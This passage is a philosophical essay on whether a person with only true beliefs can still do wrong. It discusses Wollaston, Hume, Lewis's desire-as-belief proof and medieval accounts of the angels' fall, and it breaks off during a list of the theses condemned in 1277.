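In *Of Moral Good and Evil*, the first section of *The Religion of Nature Delineated* (1722), the English philosopher William Wollaston argues that acts have meanings and can therefore be true or false. Soldiers who fire on another company declare by doing so that the others are enemies. If the others are friends, the declaration is false, even if the soldiers made an honest mistake. Someone who breaks a promise acts as if he had never made it. Someone who is cruel to a man treats him "as a post", as though he couldn't feel his injuries. Wollaston concludes that an act is wrong if it denies that something is what it is.

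Wollaston considers a debtor somewhat like Ana. The debtor argues that his creditor is a spendthrift, and that treating him as one means not paying him. Wollaston answers that the debtor can't know what the creditor will be like in future. More importantly, by keeping the money and using it as his own, the debtor denies that it belongs to the creditor. By this standard, Ana declares something false when she pays for the trip. But she needn't believe it, just as liars don't believe what they tell people. So even if Wollaston is right that wrongdoing always involves falsehood, someone whose beliefs are all true could still do wrong.

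Hume made fun of Wollaston's theory in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He imagines misbehaving with his neighbour's wife while someone watching through a window takes her for his own. If the wrong consisted in causing that false belief, he could have made himself innocent by shutting the windows. By the same reasoning, a burglar who climbed in quietly would do no wrong, and people with a squint would be immoral because they seem to greet the wrong person. These objections partly fail because Wollaston thought that an act has its meaning whether or not it misleads anyone, just as a false sentence in a locked diary is still false.

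One of Hume's better objections is that Wollaston explains morality by means of moral facts. When Ana spends the money, she treats it as hers only in the sense that she does what only its owner may do. To understand what is false about that, we must already know what property is and what people owe each other. Wollaston can't avoid this problem by appealing to nonmoral facts, such as the fact that the man treated as a post feels pain, because a torturer relies on his victim's pain rather than acting as if it didn't exist. If the torturer denies any truth, it is that the pain is a reason to stop, which is a moral truth. Hume adds that Wollaston still has to explain why false declarations are wrong, which is no easier than explaining why anything else is wrong.

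The two also disagree about how wrongs can differ in seriousness. Hume argues that an act either agrees with the truth or doesn't, so on a theory like Wollaston's all vices would be equal. Wollaston's answer is that stealing a book worth £1 violates a truth once, while taking an estate worth £10,000 in effect violates it 10,000 times. This arithmetic works because he counts in pounds. The second theft is worse because the owner loses more, and describing it as repeated falsehoods adds nothing to that explanation.

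Some right acts also deny the facts. Huckleberry Finn told the slave hunters that his father was on the raft with smallpox, and he was probably right to do so. Wollaston considers what to do when a would-be murderer asks where his victim is. He recommends silence, warning the victim or calling for help, because "truth is sacred". He allows that a lie in these circumstances would be about as small an offence as there could be, but Huck's lie doesn't seem to have been an offence at all.

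### Hume on what passions represent

Hume had a more general reason for thinking that neither passions nor actions can be true or false. In Book 2 of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues roughly like this:

1. A state of mind is contrary to truth only if it represents something and gets it wrong, like a bad copy.
2. A passion is an "original existence" and isn't a copy of anything. An angry man's anger no more refers to something else than his height does.
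3. So no passion can be contrary to truth.

Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable in two looser senses. It may depend on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that doesn't exist, or it may lead them to choose means that won't work. He thinks the fault in both cases lies in the judgement, and that the passion ends once the person sees the error. Someone who longs for a fruit, for example, stops wanting it when he learns that it tastes bad. Without such an error, reason can't condemn a passion, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. It is also not contrary to reason to prefer a good that one admits is the lesser. Hume finds this no stranger than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because of where it is placed.

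On his view, therefore, Ana can see that repaying is better and still want the trip more. This looks like a battle between reason and passion, he says, because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. Ana's concern for her friend may be calm in this way, while the trip excites her. He describes strength of mind as the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones, and says nobody has it all the time.

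The second step is the weak one. Anger is *about* something, such as a brother's remark at dinner, whereas being five foot six isn't about anything. Hume himself writes a few pages earlier that a thinking being is the "constant and universal object" of anger. He could reply that anger is a bare feeling accompanied by an idea of the brother, and that only the idea represents the brother. But this seems to describe someone who feels hot while thinking about his brother, and such a person needn't be angry with him.

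Even if passions represent things, believers in moral truths must answer another of Hume's arguments. Some of his opponents thought that such truths were eternal and bound every rational mind. Hume replies that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". His opponents would have to prove that a mind that grasped a moral truth must be moved by it. He thinks nobody can prove this in advance, because we discover what causes what only by experience. This argument is compatible with Ana knowing every moral truth, and it leaves open whether people who know such truths usually follow them.

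### The shopper and the detective

Modern followers of Hume usually express his idea by saying that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. The image comes from Anscombe's *Intention*, which describes a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys (quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in what the detective wrote. The detective corrects a mismatch by changing his list, as the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* explains. Beliefs are supposed to be like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's.

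Law sets out the argument that Humeans build on this difference:

1. Beliefs have the first direction of fit: if a belief and the world don't match, the belief is at fault.
2. States that motivate have the second: if a desire and the world don't match, it is the world that fails to fit.
3. No single state can have both directions of fit.
4. So no belief can motivate by itself.

If this argument is sound, Ana could keep acquiring true beliefs forever without any of them amounting to a desire to repay. She would also never be in error for wanting something that isn't so, since it is normal for desires not to match the facts yet.

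Michael Smith, who defended the Humean view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), tried in a later book to state the difference between belief and desire without metaphor. He said that when a person has a perception with the opposite content, a belief tends to disappear, while a desire tends to persist and make the person try to satisfy it. Sobel and Copp give counterexamples to both claims. An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles ahead but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather football fan stops wanting the San Francisco 49ers to win when they start losing. Smith could reply that the driver's belief would disappear if she *believed* what she seemed to see, but he would then be using the notion of belief to explain belief.

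These examples count against Smith's definition, but they don't show that desires can be false. Law makes a more relevant point about what kind of fault a desire can have. It sounds right to say that beliefs ought to fit the world, but odd to say that the world ought to fit our desires, because there are many desires that nobody should satisfy. Before we can say whether a desire ought to persist, we want to know what it is a desire for. Law thinks that moral and prudential standards, rather than evidence, settle the matter. A desire can then be at fault even though it doesn't describe anything.

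Law also rejects the third premise. Suppose he offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it, so one state can be subject to two conflicting standards. That seems right, but the case isn't an example of a belief that moves anyone to act.

A set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare comes closer. Smith thinks that a state with both directions of fit would be incoherent, since it would have to both change to match the facts and persist despite them. The notes reply that someone who believes racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not to make it true that racism is wrong. Because the belief and the desire have different contents, a single state could include both without conflict. Ana's belief that she ought to repay might likewise fit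 a fact and motivate her to change something else, her friend's bank balance. The notes add that Smith can still ask what we gain by supposing that such states exist. If the nurse is possible, she gives him a reason to doubt that they do. She still has the belief but has lost the motivation, which is easier to understand if the two were always separate.

Anscombe's shopper can support the alignment claim in another way. Frost (2012) develops Anscombe's contrast between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance into an account of intentional action. If Ana had decided to repay the money and then bought the trip, her decision could be compared to the shopping list, and her buying the trip to the shopper's buying margarine. She would have made a mistake without having any false beliefs. But she would have made the same kind of mistake if she had decided to cheat her friend and then paid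 her by accident, so a match between plan and action isn't enough for morality.

### Fear, admiration and desire

Many philosophers think emotions can fit their objects without copying them. Fear fits what is dangerous, and admiration fits what is admirable. In a lecture published in 1889, Franz Brentano argued that love and hate can be correct or incorrect, much as judgements can. If desire is similar, a desire fits when its object is worth wanting. Ana's desires may then fail to fit the world even though they aren't beliefs.

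Hume would reply that only the judgement behind an emotion can be mistaken, as when a man is frightened by a rope because he takes it for a snake. But a man can also be terrified of a house spider that he knows is harmless. His fear doesn't fit the spider, as he would readily admit, even though he has no false belief about it. A person with all true beliefs could have such a fear, and there is no obvious reason why her desires couldn't be unfitting in the same way.

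In "The Moralistic Fallacy" (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish the size of an emotion from its shape. Your envy of a neighbour's house has the wrong shape if his house is no better than yours, and the wrong size if his kitchen is slightly larger and you lie awake over it. Ana's desire for the trip has the right shape, because the trip would be good. It is the wrong size, because she wants it more than she wants to repay, even though repaying is better.

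D'Arms and Jacobson also warn against confusing what is fitting with what is morally right to feel. A cruel joke may be funny, so that amusement fits it, even if it is wrong to laugh. Conversely, if a billionaire will pay for a stranger's operation provided that you sincerely admire his shoes, you have an excellent reason to try, but his offer doesn't make the shoes more admirable.

A person can also act wrongly when her desires are proportionate to value. Suppose Ana owes her friend money but sends it to a stranger who needs it more. Her desires might match how much good the money could do, and she would still have given away what she owed. A father may want his daughter's recovery more than that of the child in the next bed without thinking that her life is worth more, and few people would ask him to want both equally.

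Proportionate desires might always favour the right act if "value" included the value of keeping promises and the special claim a daughter has on her father. But we would then be using our views about right and wrong to decide what was valuable, so the alignment claim would describe what good people are like without explaining what makes their acts right. It would also be too demanding as an account of right action, because a continent person who wants the guest's ice cream far more than it is worth, but leaves it alone, does nothing wrong.

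### Truth in agreement with right desire

Aristotle connects desire with truth without requiring desires to represent the world. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that pursuit and avoidance play the part in desire that affirmation and denial play in thinking. A good choice needs true reasoning and a right desire that pursues exactly what the reasoning asserts. Thinking that aims only to understand something succeeds by reaching truth, while thinking about what to do succeeds by reaching "truth in agreement with right desire", which scholars call practical truth.

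Someone achieves practical truth only if their reasoning is true, their desire is right, and both are directed at the same act. Ana's assertion that she should repay is true, but she lacks practical truth because she pursues the trip instead. The vicious diner's thinking and desire agree, but what he asserts is false. If Huck really thought he should turn Jim in, he had the right desire but false reasoning.

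Critics have suspected that this account is circular. If a desire is right because it agrees with true practical reasoning, and practical reasoning succeeds only by agreeing with right desire, then neither explains the other. The simplest solution is that Ana's conclusion is true in the ordinary way, because repaying really is best, and that a desire is right if it pursues what really is best. But then her reasoning can be true before her desire agrees with it, and bringing the desire into agreement is a further step. Aristotle seems to accept this, since he says that intellect by itself "moves nothing" and that good action needs both intellect and character.

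### The mother-in-law who looked again

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Iris Murdoch gives an attractive example of someone whose feelings improve because she sees more clearly. A mother-in-law, M, thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, common, noisy and childish, but behaves beautifully towards her throughout. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so M's behaviour towards her cannot change. M admits to herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple and spontaneous rather than vulgar and undignified.

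Murdoch thinks M has done something morally good, though no observer could have noticed it. She also thinks that people who attended properly to what was in front of them would "have no choices" left to make, because seeing the situation justly would settle what to do. On this point she is close to Socrates and McDowell.

The example gives only limited support to the case for true belief. M may be deceiving herself, as Murdoch admits some people would say. A kind description isn't true just because it is kind, and if D had really been spiteful, M would have confirmed it by looking at her justly. M would still deserve credit for trying to be fair, so her improvement began before she reached any truth about D. She was already ashamed of her jealousy, and if she had been content with her snobbery she would never have looked again. Better desires led her to truer beliefs at least as much as the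 other way round.

Ana, who has all the true beliefs, needn't have gone through anything like this. Murdoch could reply that nobody can have what M has without doing what M did, because attention is an activity a person must keep up. The nurse knows that her patient is frightened, but she isn't attending to him. If she turned round and watched his face for a minute, she might well get out of her chair. This reply is plausible, and telling her to look may be the best practical advice. But she would have to be willing to look, and her belief that he is frightened hasn't made her willing.

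### What truth can restrain

Even if Hume was wrong to deny that passions represent things, true beliefs might not correct them. In his *Ethics*, Spinoza thinks of an emotion as an idea in which the mind affirms that its body has more or less power than before. But he claims that a true knowledge of good and evil can restrain an emotion only because it is itself an emotion, not because it is true.

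Like Aristotle, he points out that the sun looks no different once we learn the truth about it. He then argues that if you fear a disaster that isn't going to happen, true news will end your fear, but if the disaster is coming, false news will end it too. In both cases, the fear ends because a stronger idea rules out the danger, and whether that idea is true makes no difference to its strength.

Spinoza combines this with three further claims. First, an emotion gives way only to a contrary and stronger emotion. Second, to know that something is good or evil is just to be conscious of pleasure or pain, so this knowledge is an emotion and produces a desire. Third, the strength of that desire depends on the person's own power, while many other desires draw their strength from external things, which are far more powerful than she is. Ana knows that repaying is good, so she must have some desire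 to do it, but the trip may produce a stronger one. Spinoza adds that a desire arising from knowledge is easier to overcome if it concerns the future and its rival concerns the present. He quotes Ovid's Medea, who sees and approves the better path but follows the worse.

The claim that knowledge of good and evil is always an emotion is open to doubt, since the nurse seems to know what would be good for her patient without feeling any pleasure or pain. But the point about false news seems correct, and it doesn't depend on that claim. How a belief affects what someone wants depends on what she believes and how firmly she believes it. Ana's concern about the rent would have faded in the same way whether the news that her friend had won the lottery was true or false, as long as she believed it equally firmly.

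Having all true beliefs would still improve Ana's desires a great deal. She would lose every desire that rested on an error, such as Hume's longing for the bad fruit, and much actual wrongdoing probably depends on such desires. But she would keep any desire that persists when she knows the facts, like the fear of the spider, and she would still want the trip more than it deserves. To have her desires in proportion, she also has to respond in proportion to what she believes. A follower of Socrates could deny that this is an extra requirement only by saying that wanting something is the same as believing it good. The Stoics came close to saying this, and David Lewis, who imagined the two gods, later offered a formal proof against a version of it.

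## Lewis's proof against treating desire as belief about the good

If a rational person's desires were just her beliefs about what is good, she could never want the wrong things while all her beliefs were true. Socrates would then only need to show that Ana was rational. In *Desire as belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel, David Lewis argued that rational desire can't work this way. His proof uses the mathematics of confidence and value, and depends on what happens when someone learns something new.

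Lewis held the Humean view that only desires move people to act, and he imagined an opponent who challenges it with a department's choice between two job candidates, Meane and Neiss. You would much rather have Neiss as a colleague, but you vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that your desire to work with Neiss is warm and your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but a cold desire can still move you. His proof answers the opponent's next possible objection, that this cold desire just *is* your belief that hiring Meane would be good.

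The opponent's claim has to be about rational people. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* that everyday akrasia would refute it as a claim about people in general, without a proof. They add that Humeans could accept it as a demand of reason. Williams (2010) reports in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that Graham Oddie found a further use for it. Even philosophers who think that beliefs never move anyone by themselves can endorse an ideal of harmony, in which a person has true beliefs about the good and wants each thing exactly as much as she believes it good. If Lewis is right, a rational person could lose this harmony just by learning something.

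### Credence and expected value

Lewis borrows three notions from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. A *conditional credence*, written C(X | Y), is someone's confidence in X supposing that Y is true. Suppose your credence is 1/2 that it will rain tomorrow, and 1/4 that it will rain and the match will be off. Your credence that the match will be off, supposing that it rains, is then 1/2. If you learn only that it is raining, your new credence that the match is off should also be 1/2. Decision theorists call this way of learning *conditionalising*.

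The *expected value* of something is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Say you think that if the department hires Meane, there is a 0.8 chance that things will go well (worth 1) and a 0.2 chance that they will go badly (worth 0). The expected value is then 0.8. Lewis takes expected value to measure how strongly a rational person desires something.

Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and let A° (pronounced "A-halo") be the proposition that it would be good if the department hired Meane. To keep things simple, Lewis starts with only two grades of goodness, 1 and 0. The *desire-as-belief thesis* says that for every rational person and every proposition A,

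V(A) = C(A°)

where V(A) is the expected value of A and C(A°) is the person's credence in A°. If you are 80 per cent confident that hiring Meane would be good, you should want it to degree 0.8.

### The proof

Lewis also needs to assume what philosophers call *invariance*, that learning that A is true doesn't change the value of A. In the example, V(A) depends on how likely things are to go well *if* the department hires Meane. Learning that it has hired Meane leaves those chances at 0.8 and 0.2, so V(A) is still 0.8.

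The first part of the proof goes like this:

1. By the thesis, C(A°) equals V(A).
2. By invariance, V(A) stays the same when you learn A.
3. The thesis still applies after you have learned A, so V(A) equals your new credence in A°.
4. Your new credence in A° is your old conditional credence, C(A° | A).
5. So C(A°) equals C(A° | A).

Line 5 makes A and A° independent, so supposing that the department hires Meane cannot change your confidence that hiring Meane would be good. Weatherson (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, finds this already absurd, because when someone with excellent moral judgement makes a decision, her choice is evidence that it is good to decide that way.

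Lewis then shows that even credences that start out independent can stop being so when a person conditionalises. Suppose you think all four combinations of truth values for A and A° are equally likely, and then learn only that at least one of the two propositions is true.

| Case | Credence at first | Credence after learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| The department hires Meane, and this would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
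| The department hires Meane, and this would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The department doesn't hire Meane, and hiring Meane would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The department doesn't hire Meane, and hiring Meane would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, C(A°) and C(A° | A) are both 1/2. Afterwards, A° is true in two of the three remaining cases, so C(A°) is 2/3. A is also true in two of the three, and A° is true in one of those two, so C(A° | A) is still 1/2. The thesis now requires V(A) to be 2/3, while the thesis and invariance together require it to be 1/2.

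Other news has the same effect. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) consider someone who learns that A and A° are *not* both true. With the same starting credences, C(A°) falls to 1/3 and C(A° | A) falls to 0. Saying that desire only roughly matches belief, or is proportional to it, doesn't help, because learning can push the two sides of the equation far apart in either direction, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) observe in *Desire Beyond Belief*.

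Lewis concluded that we must reject the thesis, because conditionalising is too reasonable to give up. He allowed that the thesis might hold in trivial cases, such as when a person has no uncertainty for new evidence to change.

### Ann and Bob overboard

The version with only two grades of goodness has a simpler problem, which Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate with a sailing accident. Your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard, and without help both will drown. You are almost certain, say 0.95, that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis you want her saved to degree 0.95. You want both saved about twice as much, so your credence that saving both would be good has to be about 1.9, but no credence can be higher than 1. To avoid this, your credence that saving Ann would be good would have to be below 1/2. With six friends in the water, your credence that saving any one of them would be good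 could be no higher than 1/6.

The two-grade version doesn't help Socrates either. Ana's trip would be good but repaying her friend would be better, so she needs beliefs about *how* good things are. A graded version of the thesis says that she should desire a thing as much as she expects it to be good, averaging over the degrees of goodness she thinks it might have. Reason would then require something like Davidson's second principle, that people want more what they judge better. Lewis also had a proof against the graded version, which again assumes invariance.

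### Does learning that A is true change its value?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a proposition's value is usually its value as news. Something you were already certain of is not news, so its value is 0. Suppose you are waiting to hear whether a friend has survived an operation. While the chances are even, you might value good news at +10 and bad news at −10. When her chances rise to 0.9, good news is worth only +2 and bad news −18. The gap is still 20, and the average is still 0, because 0.9 × 2 equals 0.1 × 18. Once you know that she has survived, hearing it again has a value of 0. Learning A has changed the value of A, so line 2 of the proof fails.

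This is a good description of one kind of wanting. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Socrates's claim in the *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't yet have. But it fits badly with the other side of the equation, belief about the good, because a woman who becomes sure that her friend will survive doesn't become less sure that survival is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that her ranking of the outcomes never changes and only the zero point of the scale has moved. In that case Lewis could measure value from a fixed zero, and invariance would hold again. Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, notes that Jeffrey accepted a claim that implies invariance, although Stefánsson thinks it clashes with other assumptions of decision theory.

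Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest changing the decision theory instead. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a sealed box, or take both it and an open box with a small sum inside. An excellent predictor has already put a million dollars in the sealed box if he expected her to take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. On evidential decision theory, the kind Lewis's proof uses, taking both boxes is bad news because it suggests that the sealed box is empty. On causal decision theory, only what her act would bring about matters, and taking both boxes can't empty the sealed one. Invariance fails on the causal theory. A player who doesn't know what she will do may value taking both boxes highly, since for all she knows the million is there. When she learns that she has taken both, she becomes almost certain that it isn't, and so values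 taking both much less.

Lewis preferred causal decision theory as a guide to action, but he thought evidential value was the right measure of desire. Winning a million dollars is highly desirable, whether or not anyone can bring it about.

Williams argues that switching to causal value doesn't save the thesis. If someone is already certain how her acts would affect the world, an act's causal value for her is the same as its value as news, so Lewis's contradiction returns. One version of causal decision theory escapes the contradiction by weighting each outcome by her confidence that it *would* happen if she acted, but Williams thinks this version gives terrible advice. In the devil's game, a player tosses a coin a great many times. If it lands heads every time, the result is hell; otherwise the player gets two sweets. Anyone who refuses to play gets one sweet. On some theories of "would",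 it is true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time, so this version gives the risk of hell no weight and recommends playing for the extra sweet.

### Strange news

Williams doubts that every proposition could be all that a rational person learns. It would be odd, for example, to learn only that "either the department has hired Meane or it would be good to hire Meane." If some propositions can't be learned on their own, people might always conditionalise and still never learn the ones that cause problems for the thesis.

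Bradley and List describe people who never receive such news. They divide each possible situation into its plain facts and its facts about value, and imagine someone who treats the two as independent, so that her credence in any combination is the product of her credences in each. As long as she learns only plain facts, such as whom the department has hired, her beliefs about value don't change. A° is then always independent of A, and she can satisfy both the thesis and invariance indefinitely.

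This shows that the thesis isn't contradictory in itself, but few people are like her. Most of us learn what is good partly from plain facts, such as what a wise friend chooses or how a joke makes somebody feel. Bradley and List accept this, and say that invariance is no longer plausible where facts bear on value. Their example is a poor sprinter who jumps well. She would like decathlon scoring to favour high-jumpers, but on learning that she will do well in the 100 metres, she might prefer the opposite. The example shows that learning a fact can change which standards a person *hopes* are correct. It is less clear that the fact should change how good she thinks a given performance would be under given standards, and Lewis meant his assumption to cover cases described so fully that the description included the standards.

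### What "good" refers to

Lewis's proof also assumes that A° is the same proposition before and after someone learns something. Hájek and Pettit deny this. On some theories, "good" is like "here", and what it refers to depends on the speaker. If "hiring Meane would be good" means "I approve of hiring Meane", you and Neiss's best friend express different propositions when you say it. Hájek and Pettit likewise let A° depend on a person's current credences and values. After you learn "A or A°", the thesis concerns a new A°, and the proof doesn't show that your credence in the new one must be 2/3.

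Lewis saw this reply coming and said it was "too easy". If A° may be any proposition that happens to have the right credence at the time, the equation will almost always hold and we learn nothing from it. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories of ethics limit what A° can be. One familiar view is that the right act is the one with the best results *as far as the agent can tell*. Which act is right for her then depends on her credences, but she can't make an act right just by wanting it.

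The reply works better for "right" in this sense than for "good" in the sense of "I approve". If Ana's belief that the trip is good were only a belief that she approves of it, her true beliefs would match her desires by describing them and could never correct them. Socrates needs beliefs about value to be true or false independently of what a person wants.

In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) claims that the proof is unsound even if invariance is true. He argues that the thesis implies C(A°) always equals C(H | A), where H is the proposition that something good happens. Your credence in A° is then a conditional credence that already supposes A is true, so learning A can't change it and line 5 is always satisfied. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating A and A° as ordinary propositions that can be true or false in any combination.

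But Campbell's equation has the same problem when someone learns "A or A°". Because A already implies "A or A°", learning it leaves C(H | A) unchanged, but the table shows that it raises C(A°) from 1/2 to 2/3. If A° is a fixed proposition, the two credences can't stay equal, and a defender of Lewis can treat Campbell's result as one more absurd consequence of the thesis. Campbell acknowledges that Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition could have a credence that always matched a conditional credence, but he calls this a different and controversial argument. He is right that the argument is different, though the difference doesn't help the thesis.

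### Desire as expected goodness

The most promising reply gives up A°. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. Her desire for A is the average of how good the world as a whole might be, with each level of goodness weighted by her credence in it conditional on A. If you think that hiring Meane is equally likely to lead to a world of goodness 10 or 4, your desire for it should be 7. Because Broome already uses conditional credences, learning "A or A°" makes no relevant difference.

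Weatherson uses an example to show why conditional credences may be the right ones to use. A woman called Hero can do one of two things. We are 50 per cent confident that the first would be good and 90 per cent confident that the second would. But Hero has superb judgement about acts of the first kind, so if she does the first, we will be certain that it was good. Weatherson thinks that what we should hope for depends on what is actually good, but he argues that people who go by their credences about what is good should *hope* that she does the first. The desire-as-belief thesis implies the opposite, because on that thesis only the unconditional credences of 50 and 90 per cent count. He allows that, if Hero goes by her credences too, she might have reason to choose the second, because it would be strange to do something on the grounds that doing it will prove it good.

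Broome's proposal connects desire only with beliefs about how good whole outcomes would be. Williams remarks that we would naturally like more, such as an account of how believing that it is good to give *this* money to charity could move someone to give it. The proposal may also be vulnerable to proofs like Lewis's. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that it conflicts, except in trivial cases, with three further conditions that seem reasonable, so anyone who accepts it must give up at least one of them.

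Lewis never tried to refute the claim that all rational people must desire the same objective good, each in proportion to how likely she thinks it. According to Campbell, he called this a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of the view he opposed. When Huw Price suggested replacing C(A°) in the thesis with C(A° | A), Lewis answered that the new equation was only this claim in another form. He was attacking the view that beliefs could produce desires even if there was nothing every rational person must want. A follower of Socrates has no reason to reject the stronger claim that all rational people must desire the same good. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that everybody wants good things. If Ana were rational and wanted good in proportion to how much of it she expected, she would want to repay her friend more than she wanted the trip.

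### Someone who already knows what is good

Lewis's counterexample needs a person who is unsure whether A would be good. Suppose Ana is certain that repaying would be good. Her credence of 1 stays the same on the supposition that she repays, and no new evidence will change it. She already knows that "either I repay or it would be good to repay", so she can't learn it. The proof therefore gives no reason to think her desire to repay can't match her belief. If her beliefs about value were true but less than certain, new evidence could shift them, and Lewis's argument would apply to her as it does to anyone else.

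But somebody would still have to show that reason requires the match. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) distinguishes how much a moral theory values an option from how much a person would want that option if she supposed the theory to be true. He describes a lottery winner who is choosing between a gift to a malaria charity and a gift to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which rates the charity gift at 1,000 and the family gift at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours relatives, which rates them at 40 and 60. Averaging the theories' ratings by her credences gives 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But if she supposed the impartial theory to be true, she would want the charity gift to degree 50 and the family gift to degree 40. If she supposed the other theory to be true, she would want them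 to degrees 10 and 60. Her desires therefore average 26 for the charity and 52 for the family, and she gives the money to her family. Makins holds that she may deserve moral criticism but isn't irrational in how she chooses means to her ends. If he is right, Ana could be certain that repaying was better and still want the trip more, without making a mistake of that kind.

Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) defends the view that desires are just beliefs, without using Lewis's equation. For Gregory, wanting to do something is believing that one has a reason to do it. Ana's desire for the trip is then the belief that she has a reason to go, which is true because she would enjoy herself. Her desire to repay is the belief that she has a reason to repay, which is also true. So even if every desire is a belief, a person with only true beliefs can have conflicting desires and act on the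 one about the weaker reason.

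## Whether a fully informed being could choose evil

Ana and the nurse are human, so a follower of Socrates can always suspect that craving or tiredness clouded what they knew. Medieval theologians discussed a case that seemed to rule this out. They believed that some angels had sinned, and angels have no bodies to tempt or tire them. Hoffmann points out in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy* that Aristotle's explanations of bad conduct don't fit such beings, who began with clear minds, no passions and no bad habits. We can ask how angels could sin even if we don't believe that any did, and the theologians used the case much as philosophers now use thought experiments.

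Most scholastic theologians took the story of the angels' fall from Peter Lombard, whose *Sentences* was the standard theology textbook by the 1240s. In his account, God created all the angels good but did not at first let them see him directly. In their first free choice, some turned to God out of love and others sinned through pride and envy. Lucifer, the highest of them, wanted to be God's equal. From then on the good angels could not sin and the bad ones could not repent.

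### Anselm's two inclinations

In *On the Fall of the Devil*, from the late eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury imagines God making an angel in stages. At first the angel has only an inclination to advantage, meaning its own happiness. It wants as much happiness as it can think of and can't want anything else, so it is neither just nor unjust. An angel with only an inclination to justice would likewise be unable to want anything but what is right, so it would deserve no credit. Anselm concludes that God gave the angels both inclinations. They could then pursue happiness within the limits of justice, or abandon justice to get more happiness.

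The two inclinations make wrongdoing possible, much as two kinds of value did in Ana's case. Lucifer could see that obedience was right and still be drawn to something else. But the loyal angels had both inclinations too, so having them doesn't explain why Lucifer disobeyed. When the student in Anselm's dialogue asks why Lucifer wanted what he shouldn't have wanted, the teacher answers that there was no cause except that he willed it.

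In Anselm's account, Lucifer rebelled without knowing everything relevant to his choice. He knew he ought not to rebel and would deserve punishment if he did, but Anselm argues that he couldn't have known God would actually punish him. If Lucifer had known, his wish to be happy would have kept him obedient, and he would have earned nothing by obeying. So Anselm agrees with Socrates that nobody freely chooses what he is certain will make him miserable. He denies only that knowing an act is wrong is enough to prevent it.

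### Aquinas on the rule Lucifer didn't consider

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, gave knowledge a larger part. Caulfield (1951), in *Practical Ignorance in Moral Actions*, quotes his claim that there can't be sin in the will without some "deception in the reason". Aquinas explained as follows how this could happen even to an angel:

1. Anyone who chooses something sees some good in it.
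2. Nothing is so bad that it has no good side.
3. A created mind, unlike God's, doesn't consider everything at once.
4. So an angel can attend to what is good about an act and leave out what makes it wrong.

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas compares Lucifer to someone who says a prayer, which is good in itself, but pays no attention to the order the Church has laid down for it. Lucifer wanted his own happiness, which was also good, without regard to the rule God had set. He needn't have forgotten the rule or believed anything false about it.

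Ana could go wrong in the same way if she booked the trip without thinking of the debt. Socrates could accept that such a lapse is possible. Aquinas has the harder task of explaining why it is a sin. In *On Evil*, he describes a carpenter who cuts a board crooked because he doesn't use his ruler. The carpenter is at fault only when he starts to cut without the ruler, since he doesn't have to hold it all the time. Aquinas thinks that Lucifer's failure to consider the rule was likewise innocent until he made a choice without considering it.

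One might object that if the carpenter never thought of the ruler, he was unlucky rather than wicked, and if he did think of it, he cut the board knowing that he should have measured it. Aquinas could reply that we blame a driver who pulls out without looking in the mirror, even if she wasn't thinking about it, because she knew that drivers should look and nothing stopped her. The reply is fair, but it makes Lucifer's rebellion look more like carelessness than pride.

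Hoffmann, in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, argues that on Aquinas's account nothing settled in advance what the angels would choose. They all acted for reasons, but nobody can fully explain why some acted for adequate reasons and others for inadequate ones. Complete knowledge would have made a difference if it had extended to the particular choice. Lucifer had not yet seen the highest good directly when he sinned. According to Caulfield, Aquinas's commentator John of Saint Thomas held that the blessed in heaven can't sin, because nobody who sees the highest good directly can set a lesser good against it.

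### The condemnation of 1277

On 7 March 1277, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277* reports, the bishop of Paris, Stephen Tempier, prohibited the teaching of 219 theses. Scholars still disagree about his motives and his targets. According to Kent (2007), in *Evil in Later Medieval Philosophy*, however, the list plainly included views held by Aquinas, who had died three years earlier. Several of the theses sound like Socrates. In the Latin list, *Opiniones ducentae undeviginti Sigeri de Brabantia, Boetii de Dacia aliorumque* (1277), Tempier forbade anyone to teach that:

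- if a person's reason is right, their will is right too;
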